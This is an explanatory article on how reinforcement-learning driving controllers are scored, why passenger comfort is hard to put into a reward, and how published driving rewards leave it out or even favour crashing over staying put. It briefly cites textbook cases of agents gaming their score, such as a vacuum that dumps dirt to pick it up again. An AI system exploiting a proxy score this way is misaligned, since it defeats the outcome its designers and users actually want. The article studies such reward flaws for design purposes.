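# Objectives that cannot be measured directly: proxy rewards, user-selected modes and user feedback in learned control

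## How a learned controller is told what to do

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. To build one that drives a car, an engineer writes a rule for scoring the driving, lets a program drive (usually in a simulator first), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program to raise its score. The engineer does not write rules for how the car should steer and brake. The method has produced programs that beat human champions at Go, car racing and drone racing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast-growing body of work that applies it to self-driving cars.

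The scoring rule has to represent everything people want from a drive. A clock can measure trip time and a meter can measure energy use, but no instrument measures the passenger's comfort. A program that learns only from its score will therefore learn nothing about comfort unless someone finds a way to include it in the score.

### States, actions, rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each time step, the controller, which they call the agent, receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. For a car, the state might include its speed and position and those of the vehicles around it. The designer partly decides what counts as an action. In one of the textbook's exercises, a driver's actions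 could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, or decisions about where to go.

The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Strictly, it gives each possible action a probability. In current driving research, it is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers.

A single reward matters little. What the learning algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole drive:

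G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

For tasks that never end, Sutton and Barto shrink each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay, which keeps the sum of rewards finite. A drive ends, so the plain sum is enough. Because traffic is unpredictable, the algorithm works with the expected return, which is the average of this sum over everything that might happen on the road. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes many algorithms as alternating between estimating how well the current policy scores and changing the policy so that it scores better. The designer's aims enter this loop only through the reward. Engineers who plan a car's motion without learning specify their aims in the same way, through a cost to be minimised, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

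The reward at each step is one number, while a drive matters to people in many ways. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and a range of effects on the world outside the car. Each of these is an attribute. The usual way to get from many attributes to one number, Li and colleagues report, is a weighted sum:

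R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a measured attribute and each w is its weight. The weights set the exchange rate between attributes. Suppose a designer sets weights of −1 per second of travel and −60 per kilowatt-hour of energy. Using an extra kilowatt-hour then raises the policy's reward only if it saves more than a minute of travel.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a reward of this form, with terms for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort. When the trained policy drives, the weight on a collision is 3.0 and the weight on moving along the lane is 0.0025. The size of a weight means little by itself, because progress adds to the score step after step, while collisions are rare.

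*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the expected return of a policy π is w · μ(π). Here μ(π) lists the total that the policy can expect to accumulate on each attribute over a drive, and the return is found by multiplying each total by its weight and adding the products. Two policies with the same expected totals on the scored attributes therefore have the same expected return, however much they differ in other respects. Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

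### A car that has to stop

A car travelling at v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) must stop at the spot where its passenger wants to get out. If it brakes with a constant deceleration a, the only decision left is how hard to brake, which determines where the braking starts.

Coming to a halt takes v/a seconds and covers v²/(2a) metres. At full speed the car would have covered the same stretch in v/(2a) seconds. Compared with an imaginary car that never slows down, then, braking costs

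v/a − v/(2a) = v/(2a) seconds.

Now suppose the only reward is −1 for every second until the car stands still. (Sutton and Barto similarly give a robot in a maze −1 for every step before it escapes.) From 300 metres out, the return is −(20 + v/(2a)). This always increases with a, so the optimum is the hardest braking that the tyres can deliver, taken here as 8 m/s², an assumed round figure for a dry road.

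| Deceleration | Braking starts | Braking lasts | Time lost | Return from 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 56 m before the stop | 7.5 s | 3.75 s | −23.75 |
| 4 m/s² | 28 m before the stop | 3.75 s | 1.9 s | −21.9 |
| 8 m/s² | 14 m before the stop | 1.9 s | 0.9 s | −20.9 |

Going from 2 to 4 m/s² saves almost two seconds, while going from 7 to 8 saves only about 0.13 of a second. The reward has no term to offset even that small saving, so the optimum stays at the limit. At 8 m/s² the seat belt has to hold the passenger back with roughly four fifths of their body weight, but the return is −20.9 whether or not the passenger enjoys this.

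A real learned policy might brake somewhat less hard than the limit allows. Learning algorithms do not find exact optima, and if the designer also penalises overshooting the spot, a policy that leaves some margin on a slippery road will score better. But any gentleness that results is accidental and would disappear with better tyres or a better algorithm.

Knox and colleagues point out that leaving an attribute out of a reward amounts to treating it as unimportant, even if the designer cares about it. In their example, a reward includes progress but ignores the passenger's experience, so the learned driving may show high acceleration and high jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A comfort term with enough weight would bring the deceleration that maximizes the reward back below the limit, provided that the designer has a measure of comfort to use in that term.

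### What people want and what the score contains

The true objective is what the people affected want from the controller, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy reward is the measurable score used in its place during training. In the stopping example, the true objective includes arriving soon and without being shaken, but the proxy reward covers only arriving soon.

Abbeel and Ng admit that, although they can both drive, they do not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. In a footnote, they suggest that the true reward in driving is perhaps our "personal happiness", which is difficult to write as a function of the states that the controller works with.

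Sutton and Barto use the term "reward hypothesis" for the claim that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies only that a suitable number exists for the passenger's purposes, and gives no procedure for finding it. Designers also can't easily tell how far off a given attempt is. Knox and colleagues looked for research on measuring how closely a reward matches the interests of the people concerned, and found none. As far as Knox and colleagues could tell, designers watch what the trained policy does and judge by eye.

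*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a simple model of this situation. People care about L attributes, but the reward refers to only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The remaining attributes are omitted factors. The paper lists designer error, sources of value that are hard to measure, and engineering cost as causes of the omissions. "Hard to measure" covers two different situations, and the difference matters a lot when the objective is comfort.

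A controller may have no sensor for a factor in its objective. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, by Russell and Norvig, describes an automated taxi whose performance measure calls for a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip. Its sensors are cameras, sonar, a speedometer, GPS, an odometer, an accelerometer, engine sensors and a keyboard. The cameras monitor the road, and the passenger uses the keyboard to request a destination. None of these sensors records whether a passenger in the back seat feels sick. Training in simulation widens the gap, because a traffic simulator models the movement of vehicles and pedestrians but has no passenger whose discomfort a sensor could detect.

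In the other situation, the sensors record plenty, but nobody knows the function from their readings to the factor. An accelerometer can report a deceleration of 2 m/s² precisely, but how unpleasant that is may depend on who the passenger is, whether they are reading or watching the road, and the previous forty minutes of driving. More sensors do not obviously help, because a designer who added a heart-rate monitor to the seat would then need the function from heart rate to comfort. Content recommendation, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use as their example, has the same problem. A platform can log every click and easily measure advertising revenue, but the quality of people's engagement is costly to measure, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard to measure.

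A designer can also leave out a factor because it concerns people they did not consider. When the car in the example brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind also has to brake hard, and starts braking later. A rear-facing radar could record the gap between the vehicles, and a penalty on small gaps is easy to write. If the designer left this term out, it was probably because they were thinking about the passenger. Knox and colleagues list many parties with a stake in how a car drives, including pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, regulators and people in other vehicles. They add that the weight each party deserves will vary with the region and the use of the car.

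Each of these gaps needs a different fix: a new sensor, a way of learning the missing function, or a longer list of people to ask. For a passenger's comfort, the main gap is the missing function, and the missing sensor is a smaller one. The driver behind is left out because nobody asks them, and a "comfort" button in the cabin would not help them. Cost can affect any of these gaps, since a designer may know how to measure something but decide that it is not worth the money.

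### Scoring outcomes when the outcome is a feeling

The textbooks agree on how to write rewards. Russell and Norvig tell designers to score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up can maximize its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Rewarding it for a clean floor would avoid this problem. Sutton and Barto say that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces and lose the game.

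Knox and colleagues support the advice with an argument about trade-offs. If fuel and collisions both belong to the true objective and are correctly weighted, training may do slightly worse on one to do better on the other, and correct weights ensure that the result is better overall. A term for keeping to the middle of the lane is only a hint about how to drive well, not a goal in itself, so a policy can collect more of it while the drive as a whole gets worse. Li and colleagues repeat the advice, and also report that researchers still use such hints because learning is slow without them.

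The advice is easy to follow for trip time, since the car can detect when it arrives. Comfort is harder because the passenger feels it and the car cannot measure it. If the designer leaves comfort out, the car brakes at the limit. The designer can instead score a cause of discomfort, such as how sharply the car slows down, but this scores the car's behavior, which both textbooks warn against. Sutton and Barto do this themselves a few pages before they give the advice. The robot arm in their example receives +1 for each object it places and a small penalty at every step for jerky motion.

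They could fairly reply that the owner of a robot arm may want smooth motion for its own sake, in which case smoothness is an outcome. The reply is weaker for a car, because passengers care about how deceleration affects them rather than about the figure itself. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that automated vehicles sometimes run without passengers. There is then no comfort to protect, so a reward that really measured comfort would let the car brake as hard as safety and wear allowed, while a fixed penalty on deceleration would still make it lose the same 2.8 seconds at every stop.

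## Measuring comfort by acceleration and jerk

To penalize hard braking in a reward, a designer has to know how much passengers dislike it. Engineers were trying to measure this long before self-driving cars. Their usual method has changed little, and every step of it loses information. They record the vehicle's motion with an accelerometer, filter out noise, reduce the result to a single value such as the peak or the average, and ask a group of people to rate the ride. They then set the comfort limit at the value where the ratings turn bad.

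### Limits from trains and standards

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reviews older limits on acceleration and jerk, most of which come from public transport. In a 1976 survey, Hoberock judged steady accelerations of 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² along the direction of travel probably acceptable, and jerk above 2.94 m/s³ unlikely to be acceptable. Förstberg (2000) found that a fifth of passengers on Swedish trains reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³, and half did at 1.18 m/s² and 0.6 m/s³.

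Hoberock's jerk limit is about five times Förstberg's higher one. The direction of motion may explain some of the difference, but the filter also affects the limit. When Förstberg processed the same recordings with a second filter, the limits came out at 0.52 m/s² and 1.18 m/s³, so the jerk limit at least doubled. Filtering also hides short jolts. Researchers who measured everyday driving reported that 99% of jerks stayed below 2.6 m/s³, but they had first smoothed the acceleration over one second, which flattens any jolt much shorter than that.

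Train limits also have to protect people who are standing or walking. In another Swedish study, walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, standing passengers somewhat more and seated passengers the most. ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control in cars, is far more permissive. Depending on speed, it allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s² and jerk of 2.5 to 5 m/s³ as the braking builds up. De Winkel and colleagues note that the standard gives no empirical grounds for these values.

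The best-known standard in the field, ISO 2631, deals with vibration that reaches the whole body, for example through a seat. An engineer passes the recorded acceleration through a filter that gives more weight to some frequencies than to others, and then takes the root mean square of the result:

a_w = √( (1/T) ∫ a_f(t)² dt )

Here a_f is the filtered acceleration and T is the length of the recording. For forward and sideways motion, the methods cover frequencies of roughly 0.5 to 10 cycles per second.

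An average of this kind suits a steady rattle better than a single hard stop. The car from the previous section brakes once from 15 m/s during a twenty-minute ride. Leaving the filter aside, a stop from speed v at deceleration a lasts v/a seconds and adds a² × v/a = va to the integral, so the average over a ride of T seconds is √(va/T). That comes to 0.16 m/s² for a stop at 2 m/s² and 0.32 m/s² for a stop at 8 m/s². The passenger feels four times the force, but the measure only doubles. The filter also suppresses slow changes in acceleration, including those in long, even braking, which are much slower than 0.5 cycles per second.

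ISO 2631 also warns that a vibration people find unacceptable in one situation "may be classified as pleasant or exhilarating in another", a difference that no filter can account for.

### 136 pulses in a simulator

De Winkel and colleagues wanted to find limits for the short pushes of ordinary driving. They seated 23 university staff and students, with an average age of 29, one at a time in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. The participants wore neck collars, kept their hands in their laps and closed their eyes. The platform pushed them forwards, backwards, left or right 136 times, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks from 1 to 15 m/s³. Each push set the seat moving and brought it to rest again, following either a smooth sine curve or a triangular one.

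The researchers collected the ratings by magnitude estimation. Participants first felt an average pulse and learned to rate its discomfort as 100. A pulse that felt twice as bad scored 200, and one that felt half as bad scored 50. Because two people may rate the same discomfort 150 and 300, each participant afterwards wrote down the number they would give to each of seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers used these numbers to convert each participant's ratings to a common scale from 1 to 7.

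Peak acceleration affected discomfort the most, increasing it for 22 of the 23 participants. In a model fitted to all participants, an extra 1 m/s² of forward acceleration added 2.3 steps on the seven-step scale, and the same increase in sideways acceleration added about 3. The table shows the highest peak acceleration, in m/s², at which each label still applied, for sine pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

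| Label | Forwards | Backwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Anything stronger counts as terrible. The "so-so" values agree fairly well with the limits from public transport. The values at the ends of the table are less reliable because no pulse had a peak below 0.4 or above 2 m/s², so figures outside that range are extrapolations.

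On average, each extra 1 m/s³ of jerk lowered discomfort by about 0.05 of a step, a small effect in the opposite direction to the one expected. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 people, increased it for 6 and made no clear difference to the other 5. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain these differences.

The shape of the pulses offers an explanation. A sine pulse with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J lasts

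T = 2πA/J seconds.

At the same peak acceleration, a pulse with more jerk is always shorter. At 1.1 m/s², a pulse lasts 0.86 seconds with a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 seconds with a jerk of 15 m/s³. The first moves the seat 13 centimetres and the second just under 4. Some participants said afterwards that the high-jerk pulses were over too quickly to bother them, while others said that the stronger kick was worse. Both groups may be describing their experience correctly, and the experiment can't separate the effect of jerk from that of duration. Twenty of the 23 participants also preferred the triangular pulses, which are shorter than sine pulses with the same peaks.

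De Winkel and colleagues fitted the ISO vibration measure to each person's ratings separately. It fit poorly, with a median R² (the share of the variation in the ratings that a measure accounts for) of 0.24. The ISO filter implies that discomfort rises with frequency over the range tested, but in the experiment discomfort fell as frequency rose. A second ISO 2631 model, which estimates the shock to the spine, reached a median of 0.61, and a model of how strongly people perceive motion reached 0.64. The outputs of both models closely follow peak acceleration, which is probably the main reason they fit well.

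The researchers' own regression on peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape reached 0.75, a good fit that depends on giving each person a separate set of weights. A reward with the same weights for every passenger would fit less well. The regression also requires the pulse shape in advance, so it can't score an arbitrary stretch of driving.

### What follows for a penalty on jerk

If a reward subtracts the squared jerk at every instant, the total penalty over one sine pulse is πAJ, where A is the peak acceleration and J is the peak jerk. Raising J from 8 to 15 m/s³ at the same A therefore nearly doubles the penalty, but the average participant found the 15 m/s³ pulse slightly more comfortable. A penalty on squared acceleration totals πA³/J, which falls as the pulse gets shorter, so it ranks the two pulses as the average participant did.

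It would be a mistake to conclude that jerk is harmless. When a car has to lose a given amount of speed, more jerk does not make the event brief. If the braking builds up to a deceleration a at a constant jerk J, holds, and fades out at the same rate, the stop takes

v/a + a/J seconds.

Stopping from 15 m/s with a peak deceleration of 2 m/s² takes 9.5 seconds with a jerk of 1 m/s³ and 7.75 seconds with a jerk of 8 m/s³. The higher jerk gives the passenger a much sharper kick but shortens the stop by only 1.75 seconds. De Winkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that higher jerk worsens discomfort. They did not test the block-shaped accelerations of abrupt braking, where jerk is extreme.

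Other experiments found the opposite. In 2016 and 2017, Bellem and colleagues found that jerk affected comfort even more than acceleration did. In a later simulator study by Bellem's group, passengers disliked braking that began with a rapid jerk lasting two seconds. Perhaps passengers tolerate a kick that ends at once but dislike one followed by sustained braking. If so, a penalty on jerk alone cannot be right, because it ignores the braking that follows. This evidence reasonably supports the weight on acceleration, but the weight on jerk is closer to a guess, and even its sign may be wrong for some passengers.

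### What the passenger sees coming

In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (2024), Horn, Rossner and colleagues gave 36 people rides on a closed test track in Germany in a Volkswagen Golf that steered and braked itself. The car slowed down for two curves, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign, using three deceleration profiles. One built up to 1.0 m/s² in a single step. The other two imitated a professional chauffeur, who lifted off the accelerator and let the car coast for about two seconds before braking. The gentler of these two peaked at 1.0 m/s² and the harder at 1.5 m/s².

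All three earned average comfort ratings above 6 out of 7, and the differences between them were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Ratings this close to the top of the scale left little room for a difference to show. In the simulator, a backward pulse of 1.5 m/s² would have counted as "bad", so a limit taken from the simulator would have ruled out braking that people on the track were happy with. The deceleration on the track built up much more slowly, with a jerk of at most 1 m/s³. The riders could also see the curve or the sign, whereas several people in the simulator had complained that not knowing what was coming was itself uncomfortable.

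The interviews showed a difference that the ratings had not. Some participants called the harder version's braking too late, risky or unsafe, while nobody described the gentler chauffeur version that way. Participants also ranked the chauffeur version first significantly more often than the harder one.

All the versions reached their target speed at the same place, so the one that braked harder had to begin later, which explains "too late". In the stopping example from the previous section, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 2 travels at full speed for almost two seconds longer before braking. Its acceleration and jerk are zero during that time, so a penalty on them is also zero. Yet these seconds, even if safe, may be the most uncomfortable of the ride for a passenger who wonders whether the car has detected the stop sign.

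A penalty on acceleration and jerk favours early braking because early braking is gentler. But it gives the same score to a hard stop for a child who has just run into the road and an equally hard stop for a traffic light that has been red all along, although passengers judge the two differently. Carlowitz and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred low deceleration but accepted more once they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. Passengers do not always prefer earlier braking, either. In a 2016 track study by Scherer and colleagues, participants thought a human-like profile with a peak of 0.81 m/s² began too soon and liked it less than a plainer one with a peak of 1.35 m/s². In Horn and colleagues' study on an empty track, some riders wanted a brisker stop at the stop sign so that they could get going again.

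### Distance and trust

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, tested whether passengers' comfort depends on a car's position on the road as well as its motion. In a moving simulator at Leeds with a full view of the road, 24 people rode along a copy of a real six-mile British road. They experienced recorded drives by one defensive and one aggressive human driver, and drives by a controller that had learned from ten other drivers. They rated their comfort from −5 to +5 on each of 24 stretches of road.

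For every stretch except a roundabout, the researchers took the maximum of each of eight measures and related these maximums to the ratings. The estimates below give the change in comfort, in points, when a measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Change in comfort |
|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | −0.93 |
| Yaw acceleration (how abruptly the car starts or stops turning) | −0.57 |
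| Yaw rate (how fast it turns) | +0.37 |
| Forward or backward jerk | +0.34 |
| Yaw (how far it turns) | +0.19 |
| Speed | +0.08, not significant |
| Forward or backward acceleration | −0.08, not significant |
| Distance from the middle of the road | −0.07, not significant |

Higher jerk went with more comfort here too, although these passengers had their eyes open. The result supports de Winkel and colleagues less strongly than it appears to, because the route had no sudden braking and the researchers had filtered the accelerations. The lack of sudden braking probably also explains why forward and backward acceleration made no difference.

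Together, the eight measures explained only 11% of the variation in comfort. This rose to 47% when the model also included who the passenger was and which of the three controllers was driving. Much of the variation therefore depended on the passenger, or on something in the driving that the eight peaks did not capture.

The finding about distance is of limited use because the simulated road had no moving traffic or pedestrians, so the researchers could test only the car's offset from the middle of the road. In an earlier simulator study with merging and braking vehicles (He et al., 2022), the size of the gap and the time left before a collision affected how much risk people perceived and how much they trusted the car. Perceived risk differs from discomfort, but the two are probably related.

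Interviews from Delft suggest that distance matters a good deal on a real street. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) took 27 people aged over 60 on a twenty-minute ride through the town and along a stretch of motorway. The participants believed the vehicle was driving itself, but a human driver was at the wheel behind a screen (a Wizard-of-Oz set-up).

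Sixteen of the 27 mentioned the distance to cars, cyclists or pedestrians, while ten mentioned acceleration and braking. They liked generous gaps and early braking. One man said the space the vehicle left in front made him trust it more than he would trust a human driver. Ten mentioned the safety driver, whose presence reassured several of them. Nine described some physical discomfort, such as bouncing over speed bumps, but still considered the ride comfortable overall.

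The hidden drivers were told to drive smoothly and keep large distances, so no passenger experienced a car that followed closely. The interviews show what passengers pay attention to, but not how many metres of gap are enough. A designer could easily add a penalty on small gaps, since the car already measures them, but would have to guess both the threshold and the weight.

Trust is harder to include. Twelve participants said their experience of the vehicle or attitude to it had changed during the ride, and many of them became more comfortable as the novelty wore off. The same braking can therefore feel different in the second minute than in the fifteenth, and a function of the car's motion alone cannot reproduce this change, whatever weights the designer chooses.

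### Long rides

Trust tends to grow during a ride, but so does motion sickness. Slow motions can cause nausea and vomiting if they continue for a long time, and de Winkel and colleagues also list fatigue, lethargy and poorer mental performance. Their experiment was not designed to detect these effects, since the longest pulse lasted two and a half seconds and participants rated each pulse separately.

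Before the drives on the German test track, which lasted about five minutes each, Horn and colleagues asked the 36 participants how quickly they usually became sick while reading or using a phone in a car. Fifteen said that symptoms began within one to five minutes on curved roads. These fifteen rated the braking no differently from the others, as might be expected after such short drives with breaks for questions between them. Horn and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tomzig and colleagues in which a stepwise deceleration similar to the chauffeur's could reduce symptoms.

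A reward that subtracts a penalty at each moment is poorly suited to motion sickness. Ten identical stops receive the same total penalty whether they occur over ten minutes or two hours. To represent sickness, the controller's state would have to include a record of recent motion, and the penalty for a given stop would have to increase with the amount of motion recorded.

Comfort also depends on what the passenger is doing. Horn and colleagues repeated every ride while participants played a game on a phone. Half of those whose answers they analysed said the game distracted them so much that they barely noticed the car's movements. Looking at a phone may therefore make braking less noticeable in the short term, but many participants also said that it makes them sick on longer rides.

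### Reading comfort from the body

The car's motion is an incomplete guide to comfort, so the alternative is to measure the passenger. People sweat more under stress, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so skin conductance can serve as a sign of stress. One man in the Delft interviews similarly inferred from his dry hands that he must have felt safe.

Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, built a test car at Siemens to study passenger comfort. Electrodes record the passenger's heartbeat and skin conductance, and camera glasses track the eyes. Other sensors measure the car's motion and the distance to surrounding traffic. The passenger turns a handheld dial throughout the ride to report comfort on a ten-point scale. On a proving ground in Germany, 23 people rode with an expert driver who drove defensively,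 normally and aggressively, first in view and then hidden behind a screen.

The published results are preliminary. In one recording of the car slowing down behind another vehicle, the time to collision fell, the passenger turned the dial towards discomfort, and skin conductance rose afterwards. During overtaking, people tended to report more stress when the car came closer to a collision or went faster, but their responses varied widely. Devriendt and colleagues don't report how well heart rate or skin conductance predicts the position of the dial, and they call for a larger group and a proper statistical analysis. Their work does not yet show that body signals predict reported comfort better than peak acceleration does.

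Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Devriendt and colleagues chose these signals because earlier studies had linked them to stress and arousal, but a passenger who enjoys fast cornering is also aroused. A reward that penalised sweating might make the ride duller for that person without making it more comfortable. Because the rise is delayed, a learning algorithm would also have to work out which of the car's earlier actions had caused it.

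Training in a simulator cannot use these signals directly because there is no passenger on board. The researchers plan to collect examples in the test car, then train a model to predict the passenger's response from objective measurements alone. A designer could use this model's output as the comfort term in a simulator. The policy would then be optimized for predicted comfort, so the actual comfort would depend on how accurate the predictions are in situations that the 23 passengers never experienced.

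## What published driving rewards leave out

Measures of comfort are imperfect, but designers who want a comfortable car have to include one in the reward. To see how researchers were writing driving rewards, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, mostly at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and asked the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward and related settings, such as the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

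The audit has eight checks. Most need only a description of the reward, but the search for loopholes starts from bad behaviour in a car that has already been trained. The audit is several years old, but the checks work just as well on newer rewards.

### Ten rewards and one acceleration penalty

The simplest check is to list what matters in a drive and see which items have no term in the reward. Knox and colleagues print all ten rewards in an appendix, though they did not count how many papers left out comfort. Only one of the ten penalises acceleration, and none penalises jerk. Two others penalise certain steering angles, which might make the ride a little smoother.

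The reward with the acceleration penalty comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second on the road and another 0.1 for every tenth of a second in which the car accelerates or brakes, however strongly. When the car has to stop from 15 m/s, this second "smoothness" penalty subtracts 7.5 points at a deceleration of 2 m/s², because the braking lasts 7.5 seconds, but only 1.9 points at 8 m/s². If the car can choose how hard to brake, the penalty is smallest when it brakes as hard as it can.

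Most of the 19 papers also rewarded behaviour instead of outcomes. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of them did, and considered another two arguable. The rewards included penalties for changing lanes, drifting from the middle of the lane or having the turn signal on, and a bonus for overtaking. A lane-change penalty lowers the reward for a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

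Knox and colleagues accept such hints, which speed up learning, if the designer keeps them separate from the true reward and reports the score on both. Some ways of constructing hints also provably leave the best policies unchanged. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used hints, and none of the eight described such a separation or guarantee.

### A crash that outscores a parked car

Another check compares two drives and assumes people would agree on which is better. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

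The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. Its reward gives one point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car is entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway scores about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a parked car scores 0. (One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world safety standards.)

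Knox and colleagues also check how much risk the two rewards that passed allow. For each, they calculate an indifference point, the success rate at which attempting the drive has the same expected return as staying put. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections, some with an obstructed view. Their reward subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. The returns below assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that the attempt times out after 20.

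| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Waits until time runs out | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Crashes halfway across | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

Let p be the probability of crossing safely and 1 − p the probability of crashing. Attempting the crossing and waiting have the same expected return when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83.

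A policy that completes about five safe crossings for each crash scores the same as one that refuses to cross. A policy that crashes on one crossing in seven therefore scores higher than one that refuses. Knox and colleagues put the length of a crossing at 20 metres, so the break-even rate is one collision every 0.11 km.

LeTS-Drive's reward is the stricter of the two, with an indifference point of about one collision per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel 2,000 times as far between collisions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the intersection reward, because crossing traffic is one of the most dangerous parts of a drive and the human figures average over all roads, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. To match the drunk teenagers' distance per collision, the penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about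 180,000 instead of 10.

The time limit also affects the risk the reward allows. Isele and colleagues gave the car 60 seconds when its view was obstructed. Waiting then loses 3 points instead of 1, and p falls to 0.65, so a policy that crashes on one crossing in three still scores higher than waiting. A designer could easily change the time limit for convenience without realising it affects safety.

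A low collision penalty is useful early in training, when a policy crashes constantly and a heavy penalty may teach it only to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, looked at the result and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the driving.

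Such a reward may suit only the algorithm and situations its designers used while tuning it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, so the final policy may find ways to earn reward that never appeared during tuning. Tuning by eye is especially unreliable for comfort, because a designer watching a simulated car will notice a collision but can't feel whether the car brakes at 2 m/s² or 4 m/s².

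### Ratings, repeat custom and money

Knox and colleagues also tried to write some of the missing terms themselves and found that even progress towards the destination was difficult to define. If the reward counts the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

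Knox and colleagues first considered measuring passenger experience by averaging the ratings that passengers give at the end of each ride. But people do not always report their experience accurately, and a survey after every trip might annoy them. Researchers who study behaviour often prefer observing people to asking them, so Knox and colleagues also considered measuring whether a passenger uses the service again. They did not develop this idea, and it has its own problems. A passenger may return because the service is cheap or because no other car is available, and a decision made a week later gives little information about which stop was too sharp. They concluded that passenger experience was too loosely defined for them to say exactly what to measure.

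Even with a good measure of every attribute, a designer would have to weigh minutes against injuries and fuel. Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in money, so that the designer can add the terms without weights. The reward would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. For outcomes with no market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay. Governments already do this for the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60.

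Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving car on such a reward. Under the proposal, researchers could set the weight on comfort by asking people, for example, how much they would pay for gentler braking, rather than choosing it arbitrarily. But a price per unit of discomfort is useless until the car can measure how much discomfort it has caused. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so unless the designer corrects for this, the reward would give more weight to the comfort of rich passengers.

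### What the 2024 review found

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed a set of driving rewards that partly overlaps with the audit's and includes papers from as late as 2023. Nine papers had no comfort term, including the CARLA and intersection papers and four from 2022 and 2023, so the omission continued after the audit appeared. Another 13 papers had at least one term that the review classes as comfort.

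| What the reward takes into account | Papers |
|---|---|
| Strong acceleration or deceleration | 6 |
| Large steering angles or counter-steering | 4 |
| Jerk | 3 |
| Hard braking specifically | 2 |
| Headway to the vehicle in front | 1 |

Abouelazm and colleagues compared these terms with a definition of comfort from Bellem's group, which includes right of way and both lengthwise and sideways acceleration and jerk, and found that no paper they reviewed covered all of it. They also warn that penalizing hard braking can conflict with safety, since hard braking sometimes prevents a crash.

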